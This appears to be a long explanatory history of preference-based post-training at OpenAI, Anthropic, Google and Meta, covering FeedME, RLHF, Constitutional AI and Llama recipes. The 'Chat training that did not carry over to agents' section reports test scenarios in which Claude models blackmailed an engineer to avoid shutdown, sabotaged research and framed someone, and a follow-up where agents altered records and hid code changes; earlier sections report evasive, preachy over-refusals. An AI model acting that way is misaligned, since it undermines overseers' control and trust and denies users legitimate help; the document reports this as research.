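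Many readers missed the footnote or read little into it, and assumed that text-davinci-002, a leading model on the API in 2022, was an RLHF model. In November 2022, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture written under the name Janus, described how narrow that model's outputs were. Its original title ended with "due to RLHF".

Mode collapse here means a model puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs when many would be reasonable. When Janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?", it kept replying that there was no one answer to the question, often with more than 99% probability on each token. When Janus edited the reply partway through, the model usually returned to almost the same ending. Raising the temperature to 1.4, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, also made little difference. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100,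 text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while the base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

Within weeks, Janus heard from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Janus apologized for helping to spread the error and said that dozens of people had discussed the model's behaviour "due to RLHF" with Janus over several months without objecting.

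Soon afterwards, OpenAI published an index of its models for researchers. It listed text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and two smaller models under FeedME, a method of supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It listed the new text-davinci-003 as trained with PPO against a reward model. Scale AI, which had supplied some of InstructGPT's labellers, gave the same account in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, but cited the index, so its account is not independent confirmation.

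### FeedME and PPO on the same prompt

In this invented example, a model has only three possible responses to the prompt "Suggest a name for a grey cat". Labellers rate each response out of 7 for FeedME, and a reward model trained on comparisons scores each one for RLHF. The last column is calculated with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with β = 1.

| Response | Starting probability | Rating | FeedME, if imitation is perfect | Reward score | RLHF optimum |
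|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ash" | 0.20 | 7 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| "Smoky" | 0.50 | 6 | 0.00 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| "Cats are mammals." | 0.30 | 1 | 0.00 | −2.0 | 0.01 |

FeedME keeps "Ash" and discards the other two responses, so training doesn't show the model that "Smoky" was nearly as good and the third response was useless. The reward model records that difference, and the RLHF policy keeps producing both names. PPO also trains on samples from the current policy, while FeedME imitates a fixed collection of responses.

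The example does not show that FeedME always gives narrower outputs. With the same scores and β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, the RLHF optimum would give "Ash" a probability above 0.9999. Actual training stops well before either extreme, and a model trained on thousands of prompts can't simply memorize one answer to each.

The two methods are also mathematically closer than their names suggest. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 to every response rated 7 and 0 to all others. If the model being trained generated the responses, a basic reinforcement learning step adjusts it in the same direction as training it to imitate the responses rated 7. But the samples for FeedME came from other models. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team, said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had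 trained the models in that mix. If some were RLHF models, text-davinci-002 may have learned to imitate behavior that RLHF had produced.

### Whether OpenAI misled its readers

The dispute resumed in early 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where much of this research had appeared, when a critic accused OpenAI of lying about its research. The accusation rests on the wording of the announcement, which describes RLHF, reports what "the resulting InstructGPT models" can do, and then says that these models are on the API. The critic challenged others to name one person who had understood the situation correctly during the ten months or so between the announcement and the index.

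A defender of OpenAI replied that the company never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper. The footnote had disclosed a different method from the first day. The paper also stated that the earlier models on the API had learned only from demonstrations, so a careful reader could have known that "InstructGPT" covered more than one kind of training. But the defender agreed that the mistake was easy to make and that OpenAI as an organization had done little to correct it, although individual researchers had.

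The two sides therefore disagree mainly about intent, and the public documents can't settle that. The footnote is strong evidence against the charge of a plainly false statement. But "similar but slightly different" was a poor description of a method with no reward model and no PPO, and readers could not have learned from the footnote that the commercial models lacked the step the announcement had called its core technique.

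### What the error did to research

The mistake affected outside researchers who used the API to study RLHF's effects. Any experiment that presented text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-002 as an RLHF model had actually tested a model trained with a form of supervised fine-tuning. The mistake did not affect Ouyang and colleagues' results, because they tested their own PPO models.

The wrong label also seemed to explain the essay's findings. Janus wrote in the correction that RLHF had been an attractive explanation because reinforcement learning is known to reduce variety. In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, also from Conjecture, reported that people still believed in the supposed link between RLHF and mode collapse after the correction, and that several later posts took it for granted.

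That post repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which did use RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared, and four prompts asking for random numbers showed no consistent pattern across the models. In the original essay, text-davinci-002 also repeatedly cut a story short by making its narrator leave. The base model davinci did much the same in six of ten attempts, though at a low temperature, which itself makes outputs more alike. The post suggested that RLHF might preserve variety because the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but a penalty as weak as InstructGPT's may have little effect.

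These few prompts don't rule out that RLHF narrows a model's output, either. The post noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had found the model's probabilities less reliable after RLHF. A commenter who had written poetry with both models found text-davinci-003 much narrower than text-davinci-002. The commenter argued that the tests measured the wrong thing, because a model can have many choices for each next word and still end every story the same way.

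Janus's original comparison had a second error. It compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, but the index showed that text-davinci-002 came from a newer base model, code-davinci-002. Some of the differences could have come from the base model rather than fine-tuning. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 doesn't isolate the effect of PPO either, because their training data may also differ. OpenAI warned that it generally used the best data available when it trained each model.

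At least one finding, the reply about bugs, may have come from what labellers liked, whichever algorithm OpenAI used. The InstructGPT paper had already reported that its PPO models sometimes answered that a question had no single answer, and had traced this to labellers being instructed to reward humility. According to OpenAI's footnote, the models on the API learned from the same human feedback data. Testing this explanation would require training models on the same data with each method, which outsiders could not do through the API.

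### What OpenAI said about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, days after text-davinci-003. This time, OpenAI said directly in the main text of the announcement that the model itself had been trained with RLHF.

The ChatGPT announcement also described how the data collection differed from InstructGPT's. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogues, combined it with these conversations, and used the mixture for supervised fine-tuning. For the reward model, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It then ran PPO, and repeated the process several times. The announcement acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy, and blamed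 this on trainers' preference for longer answers and on over-optimization.

This was a first-hand account of the product itself, but it contained almost no measurements. OpenAI did not give the model's size, the number of trainers or how it chose them, the number of conversations and rankings, the accuracy of the reward model, or the strength of the KL penalty. It also didn't say whether it had again mixed pre-training text into PPO, and it published no comparison of versions with and without each step.

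In its announcement, OpenAI said it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022. That series included both the base model code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, which had already been trained with FeedME, so readers could not tell which kind of model OpenAI had started from.

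## Anthropic: from paid comparisons to a written constitution

In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic published a detailed account of using RLHF to train a chatbot. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes research models with up to 52 billion parameters that learned from the judgments of paid labellers. By the end of that year, Anthropic was experimenting with having a model make some of those judgments itself, guided by written principles. By 2026 it was also training models on texts about the principles, while its public descriptions of how it trains its products had grown shorter.

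### Separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness

Labellers chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn, and picked one to continue with. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, labellers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery. They picked the more harmful response, so these conversations tended to become more harmful.

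Anthropic mostly let its labellers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them by how well they wrote, whereas OpenAI had screened its InstructGPT labellers for agreement with its researchers. Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with their labellers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's summarization project. The labellers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with broken web links.

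| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The response a reward model scored highest, usually out of 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

The recipe left out supervised fine-tuning on examples written by labellers. The policy started from a base model trained to act as if its prompt always contained sample conversations with a good assistant. The researchers then trained a reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, and ran PPO against it.

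### Retraining on fresh comparisons

The third row of the table comes from a cycle that ran for about five weeks. The researchers trained the best policy they could, had labellers compare its responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They did this to keep the reward model reliable as the policy improved. Their final reward model picked the labeller's choice 74% of the time for responses from the starting model, but only 67% of the time for responses from the RLHF models, which were harder to tell apart.

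To check that the gain didn't just come from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the starting model, and the other used an even mixture of all three sources. Labellers clearly preferred the second policy, which is good evidence that comparisons of better responses make better training data. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of weekly retraining from that of the selected responses in the second row, and the researchers thought their labellers had probably improved during the project too.

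### Reward and distance from the starting model

The researchers also found a regularity in how the reward rose. For much of training,

gain in reward ≈ c × √KL,

where KL is measured from the policy's starting point and c is a constant for that run. Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the KL divergence. If a policy gained 1 point by the time its KL was 4, it would gain 2 points at a KL of 16.

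They explained this by considering a small change of size ε to the policy. KL is zero at the starting policy and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum there and grows with ε². The starting policy has not yet been optimized for reward, so reward is not at a flat point there and changes in proportion to ε. Reward therefore grows with the square root of KL. The argument holds only for small changes, but the relation lasted through much of training, which suggested that RLHF had kept the policy fairly close to where it began. The researchers conjectured that, in this region, RLHF might focus a model on behaviour it already has rather than teach it new skills.

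The KL penalty had little to do with this. The researchers set its coefficient at 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's value, and KL usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the policy's reward by less than 0.1 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.1 means people would prefer the higher-scoring response only about 52.5% of the time. The researchers wrote that the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary".

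Anthropic tested for over-optimization without collecting new human judgments. It split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one model to train the policy and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust. The test can miss errors that both reward models share, and shared errors are likely when the same labellers produced both halves.

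### The conflict between the two aims

A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness choices, and one trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the helpfulness choices. The most helpful response to a request for help with a robbery is usually the most harmful one. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this for the reward models, especially the large ones. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for the largest model.

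The policies were harder to fix, and many early ones gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. Labellers had picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the data contained examples of what to avoid but few skilful replies to harmful requests. Replying "I can't answer that" scored well and was easy to learn. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", their term for a model that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem.

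RLHF hurt Anthropic's models less on standard benchmarks than OpenAI's experience had suggested. It lowered the scores of the small models, but the two largest did better than their base models on every benchmark except a trivia test.

Anthropic published the helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised to release the harmlessness data later. The collection, known as HH-RLHF, gave outside researchers preference data from an AI company, although the developers of one open recipe got poor results from its prompts in 2026.

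### Constitutional AI, stage one: critique and revision

In December 2022, many of the same researchers tried to train a harmless model without any human judgments of harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote that they wanted to get rid of evasive answers, to change a model's goals without paying for new labels, and to find out whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems. They also argued that a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, is easier to understand than tens of thousands of comparisons, which nobody can read and summarize.

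The first stage produces examples for supervised fine-tuning:

1. A model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone responds to a prompt designed to elicit harm. When a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for instance, it recommends an app.
2. The researchers' software adds an instruction to identify ways in which the response is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes a critique, here that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
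3. A second instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The model now advises against the plan.
4. The cycle repeats, four times in all, each time with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.
5. The researchers fine-tune a base model on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful responses so that it stays useful.

They used 182,831 harmful prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a model generated the rest. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later revisions removed little more.

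The critiques were often wrong. When asked the question about stealing from a grocery store that InstructGPT had also handled badly, the model first suggested taking small items at busy times, then recommended food banks in its first revision. In its fourth critique, it objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision worked almost as well. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, but critiques that are often wrong and barely affect the revision are weak evidence of why the model changed its answer.

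### Stage two: comparisons made by a model

The second stage is RLHF, except that a model compares the responses instead of a person. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. Another model, usually a base model, receives the conversation, one of 16 principles for comparing responses, and the two responses, labelled A and B. Under one principle, the better response is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

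The judge's answer is a pair of probabilities. Suppose it gives "A" a probability of 0.3 and "B" a probability of 0.1, with the rest going to other tokens. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25, and the reward model trains on those numbers:

loss = −0.75 × log σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.25 × log σ(r_B − r_A).

This loss is lowest when A scores log 3, or about 1.1 points, above B. With an all-or-nothing label, the loss on that pair would always fall as the gap widened, so training would keep pushing the scores apart. In the experiments, the graded labels worked much better.

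The researchers also tried having the judge reason step by step before answering. This improved its accuracy on test questions, but it then assigned nearly all the probability to one option, and the resulting policies gave more extreme responses. They fixed this by restricting every label to between 0.4 and 0.6, which limited the score gap implied by any single label to about 0.41 points.

Human judgments remained an important part of the method. The final reward model was trained on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, more than 40% of the total, and 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, all made by a model. The model that wrote the first drafts and critiques had also been trained on human comparisons. People wrote the principles, the worked examples in the judge's prompt and a large share of the other prompts.

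### How well it worked

Labellers judged the new models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness. The new models were almost never evasive, but with too much training they became preachy and ended most replies to harmful prompts with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers reduced this by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction, which required no new labelling.

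The comparison favoured the new method in one respect. For these tests, Bai and colleagues told labellers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The labellers who produced the older harmlessness data had no such instruction, so the model trained on that data probably learned to be evasive. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better definition of harmlessness, which human labellers could also have followed. On a separate measure, which used a model to predict how harmful a person would rate each conversation, the older method's model trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness also became steadily less harmful, while the one trained on helpfulness alone became more harmful.

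The researchers said that they had chosen the principles ad hoc and that a wider group should redevelop them. They also warned that reducing the need for human feedback could lead developers to release models that few people had observed.

### AI feedback against human feedback

Researchers at Google ran the more direct test. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained otherwise similar policies on human comparisons or on comparisons made by PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. The judge tended to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and averaged the answers. People then evaluated the trained policies:

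| Source of feedback | Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | Replies rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 64% |
| People | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| AI | 71% | 63% | 88% |

The differences between human and AI feedback in the first two columns are not statistically significant, and people showed no clear preference when they compared the two policies directly. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining both kinds of feedback did not improve on human feedback alone.

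The harmlessness result needs more caution. The human labels came from Anthropic's dataset, and Anthropic had found low agreement between its labellers and researchers, so the 12-point gap may partly reflect the quality of those labels. The policies were also small, and their judge was a much larger model that could pass on some of its ability. But when a judge of the same size as the policy supplied the labels, people still preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time.

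Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. This did at least as well, and it avoided having a reward model go out of date as the policy changed. Lambert describes how the same idea later grew into rewards based on rubrics (written lists of criteria) for tasks whose answers software can't check.

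### Character training

Anthropic then applied the method to personality. In *Claude's Character* (2024), the company said that its Claude 3 models, released that year, were the first to have "character training". This was meant to give the models traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness, as well as training them to avoid harm.

The procedure is a variant of Constitutional AI. Claude writes possible user messages related to a trait, such as questions about its values. It then reads a description of the traits, writes several responses to each message, and ranks them by how well they fit the description. Anthropic trains a reward model on the rankings. The company said this process needs no human interaction or feedback, though its staff still chose the traits.

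Unlike the two 2022 papers, this is a first-hand account of a product, but it provides much less evidence. Anthropic gave the order of the steps but no dataset sizes and no comparison of Claude with and without this training step, so readers can't tell how much of Claude's manner comes from it.

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a much fuller document that sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote it mainly for Claude to read and listed several Claude models among the contributors. Axios (2026) reported in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* that people at the company had previously called it the "soul" doc. Anthropic says the constitution plays a "crucial role" in training and has final authority over its other guidance for Claude. OpenAI has also written a long specification for its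 models and used written rules as a source of reward.

### Shorter descriptions of the released models

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) publishes a summary of each recent model, with a few lines on training:

| Model | Release | Methods Anthropic names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Human feedback, Constitutional AI |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Human feedback, Constitutional AI, training of character traits |
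| Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | September to November 2025 | RLHF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Human feedback, AI feedback, character traits from the constitution |
| Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | AI feedback, character traits from the constitution |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | "Substantial post-training and fine-tuning" |
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 5.5 | April to October 2026 | "Substantial post-training" |

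For the models in the last two rows, Anthropic adds only that the goal was an assistant whose behaviour aligns with the values in the constitution. The changes in wording across the table do not prove that Anthropic gave up human feedback, first for Sonnet 4.6 and then altogether, though they could be read that way.

Anthropic introduced its list of methods for Sonnet 4.6 with "a variety of techniques including", so it did not present the list as complete. Its summary of that model's training data shows that labelling services and paid contractors still supplied data. This doesn't prove that Anthropic used RLHF, because they may have done work other than comparing responses.

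From Mythos Preview onwards, Anthropic also stopped mentioning labelling services and contractors, and referred more generally to "public and private datasets". Both descriptions became vaguer at the same time, as they would if Anthropic had rewritten its template. A change in training could have prompted the rewrite, but we can't tell from the summaries whether it did. The system card for Opus 5, released in July 2026, still has a heading for crowd workers.

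Outsiders can now learn less from these summaries. In 2025, a reader could learn from them that Anthropic used human comparisons on a given model. For the models released since April 2026, they give the aim of post-training but none of its methods.

### Chat training that did not carry over to agents

In May 2026, Anthropic gave far more detail about one part of its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated a failure that the company had found when testing its Claude 4 models as agents, which use tools such as email to carry out a task over many steps. In one invented scenario, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's shorter version of the post, also titled *Teaching Claude why*. When the company first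 described the tests, in *Agentic misalignment*, it said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour or had failed to remove something the base model had learned from its text. They settled mainly on the second. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training data was ordinary chat-based RLHF data that involved no tool use. This had been enough for chatbots, but in the blackmail scenario the model seemed to treat its prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and to act as an AI in fiction might. It misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In a small version of the post-training, misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, which fits a failure to remove the behaviour better than an accidental reward for it.

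They then compared ways to fix Claude Sonnet 4, using the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of the model resisting very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples, with responses that also reason about ethics and values | 3% |

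The second row is surprising, because every example showed the right action in almost the same situation as the test. Choosing examples by their scores from Anthropic's RLHF reward model worked even worse. The researchers thought that this reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such settings. They called it the model "we use for RLHF" a month after Anthropic had stopped naming RLHF in its summaries, and the present tense is a small sign that the company hadn't dropped the method.

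They generated the third row's responses by adding instructions to the prompt that encouraged ethical reasoning, then removed the instructions before training. The model therefore learned to reason this way without being asked. With almost three times as much data, the rate fell to about 1%.

Training on near-copies of a test can hide a problem without solving it, so the researchers also built a dataset that looked quite different from the test. It consisted of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This "difficult advice" data matched the best result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each response with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without it, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

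In another experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, before teaching it to chat. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a test on a smaller model, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. The model learned directly from text about the constitution, whereas in 2022 the constitution's principles had guided a judge that compared responses.

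The researchers also tested the effect of the missing tools more directly. When they added descriptions of tools to existing chat exercises where the tools were of no use, the model improved faster on the misbehaviour tests. They describe the effect as substantial in their introduction but as "small but significant" in their results. The lack of tools in the RLHF data is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but the experiments more strongly support the value of training on good reasons.

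This is better evidence about Anthropic's products than the summaries on its Transparency Hub, because the researchers say which findings the company used. Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models it trained on scenarios resembling the tests, so their near-perfect scores mean less. In situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. The experiments don't show how much each change contributed to the released models, because most used small or mid-sized models and Anthropic changed several parts of its training at once.

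A perfect score also covers only the situations tested. A 2026 follow-up study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog placed agents in a wider range of simulated jobs and found other failures, including agents that altered records and hid a change to code.

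## Llama 2 and Llama 3, and how preference data is bought

In 2023 and 2024, Meta described at length how it trained its chatbots, while OpenAI and Anthropic published few details about how they trained theirs. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) covered Llama 2-Chat, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covered the next generation, with up to 405 billion. Both families are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, but Meta did not release the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 or the comparisons it paid people to make.

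### 1.4 million comparisons

Meta began Llama 2-Chat with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on public collections of example responses, but many of these collections lacked variety and quality. The researchers set aside millions of the examples, paid vendors for better ones, and stopped after collecting 27,540. They compared 180 of the human-written responses with the fine-tuned model's and found that the model's were often as good. They concluded that labellers could spend more of their effort comparing responses.

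For each comparison, a labeller wrote a prompt, read responses from two different versions of the model, and chose one. Using two versions made the responses more varied. The labeller also rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety, and for safety it told labellers to write prompts that might provoke a bad response. In 35% of the safety pairs, both responses were unsafe. Meta left out every pair in which the labeller had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because the researchers believed that safer responses would also be better.

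Touvron and colleagues set their collection beside the public datasets of the time:

| Dataset | Comparisons, by Meta's count | Average turns | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness and safety | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 799 |
| Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site | 1,038,480 | 1.0 | 440 |
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 | 1.0 | 371 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 122,387 | 3.0 | 252 |
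| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | 1.0 | 338 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 43,966 | 3.0 | 153 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 1.0 | 123 |
| OpenAI, WebGPT | 13,333 | 1.0 | 237 |

The public datasets other than Stack Exchange were together about a third the size of Meta's. Meta's examples were also much longer, and most of the public ones had only one turn.

The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, because Meta kept adding labellers and they worked faster with practice. The last three batches made up 45% of the total.

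### Why Meta needed fresh comparisons

Before each new round of training, Meta collected comparisons of responses from its latest models, because each version wrote differently from the last and a reward model trained only on older comparisons would have gone out of date. Anthropic's experiments had supported this practice a year earlier.

New comparisons also became harder to make. As both responses in a pair improved, labellers rated far more pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure". Meta had also planned to move from simple prompts to more complex ones. For Llama 3, it trained only on pairs in which the labeller had called one response better or significantly better.

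While Meta waited for its own comparisons, it trained its first reward models on the public datasets, which contained older data from other models. It saw no harm from keeping these datasets in the mixture, and thought they might make the reward models harder to exploit.

### Two reward models

Anthropic had found that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each. It started both from a version of the chat model so that they would share its knowledge and be less likely to reward invented facts.

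Meta also used the labellers' ratings of how much better the chosen response was. It subtracted a margin m from the difference in scores:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

In one version, the margin m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the rest. If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the other 0.2, the loss is about 0.31 without a margin and −log σ(0), or about 0.69, with a margin of 1, so training with the margin pushes the scores further apart. Larger margins of up to 3 raised the helpfulness model's accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but its overall accuracy only from 62.5% to 62.9%. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the amount of data grew.

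These are the final models' rates of agreement with the labeller's choice:

| Labeller's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The overall figures are lower than the 72.4% that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT, but Meta's pairs were probably harder, since the same helpfulness model scored 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries and 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. When asked to pick the better response, GPT-4 agreed with Meta's labellers only about 58% of the time. The test favoured Meta's reward models, which had learned from labellers following the same guidelines, but the result suggests that in 2023 a strong general model was not yet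 a good substitute for those labellers.

PPO needs a single reward, so Meta combined the two scores with a rule. If the prompt was tagged as risky or the response's safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses.

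### Five versions of Llama 2-Chat

Meta trained five versions of the model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, as comparisons arrived. Until V4, it used only rejection sampling, scoring the latest 70-billion-parameter model's responses with the best reward model available. After that, it also ran PPO on the model produced by rejection sampling before sampling again.

*Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 episode of Lambert's Interconnects podcast, summarizes Meta's recipe as rejection sampling followed by PPO in every round. This is a simplification, since Meta used PPO only near the end.

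Rejection sampling generates many responses to each prompt, all from the model as it was at the start of the round. PPO generates one response per prompt but updates the model after every step, so later responses reflect earlier updates. Touvron and colleagues noted that this difference matters less when a developer repeats rejection sampling with newer models, as they did.

Only the largest model generated responses for rejection sampling. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected responses, so they partly imitated a stronger model.

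RLHF-V3 learned only from responses V2 had generated, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data. It reported that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but gave no figures.

For PPO, Meta set the KL penalty at 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Both values fall between the 0.02 OpenAI had used for InstructGPT and the 0.001 Anthropic had used for its 2022 models. Training lasted 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 responses.

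In each round, the researchers first compared candidate models using scores from their latest reward models, because this was cheaper than asking people. Those scores could have hidden reward over-optimization, so they also scored the candidates with another reward model, trained on public data. The two sets of scores had not diverged, and the researchers suggested that the repeated updates had helped. They confirmed the major versions with human evaluations.

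In those evaluations, the largest Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on 36% of about 4,000 prompts, tied on 31.5% and lost on the rest. The prompts included no coding or reasoning. Meta gave both models the same system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). When it removed ChatGPT's system prompt, Llama's win rate rose to 44%. That change was larger than the gap between Llama's wins and losses, so the results support calling Llama competitive with ChatGPT, but not ranking one above the other.

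Many of the researchers had started the project preferring supervised examples to reinforcement learning, which had a reputation for instability. They ended it convinced that RLHF was highly effective, particularly given its cost and the time it took. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate people also learns from the worst examples and can't exceed the best writers, while labellers can recognize a good response they could not have written. Their judgment comes from using both methods at scale, not from the equal-hours test that Stiennon and colleagues had said they couldn't afford.

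### One round of Llama 3

For Llama 3, Meta repeated the following procedure six times:

1. **Comparisons.** Labellers talk with several of the latest models. At each turn, they compare responses from two of them and rate how much better one is. They can then edit the better response, or tell the model how to improve it. This gives some prompts a ranking of three responses: edited, chosen and rejected.
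2. **Reward model.** Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, apart from near-ties.
3. **Rejection sampling.** For each of the labellers' prompts, the best recent model generates between 10 and 30 responses, and the reward model selects one. For a skill such as coding, Meta may use the model that is best at that skill.
4. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Meta fine-tunes the base model on the selected responses, synthetic examples for particular skills, and a small amount of data curated by people. It starts again from the base model, so improvements from earlier rounds carry over through the data.
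5. **DPO.** Meta trains the result with direct preference optimization (DPO), mainly on the newest comparisons.

At each training stage, Meta also averaged the parameters of models trained with different data or settings.

The reward model could use every batch of preference data because it had to score a wide range of responses. DPO used the latest batches because it adjusts the policy directly, and responses from recent models were closer to the policy's own.

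Meta used the reward model only to choose which responses to fine-tune Llama 3 on, not to supply rewards to a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO. Human comparisons therefore shaped Llama 3 twice in each round, through this selection and through DPO.

Models generated most of the fine-tuning data, and Meta had to clean it. Data from early rounds had too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so the researchers wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. They also had the reward model and a version of Llama 3 each rate the quality of every example. The two ratings often differed, and Meta kept examples that got a high rating from either model because this found more of the good examples in an internal test.

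Training the 405-billion-parameter model on code it had written didn't help, and sometimes made it worse, so Meta ran the code to check it. The model wrote a solution and tests for it, and revised its work when a check failed. Meta kept only the conversations that passed every check, in a dataset of about one million. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, and the model then corrected them. Later developers used automatic checks of this kind as rewards for reinforcement learning, but Meta used them to select examples for the model to imitate.

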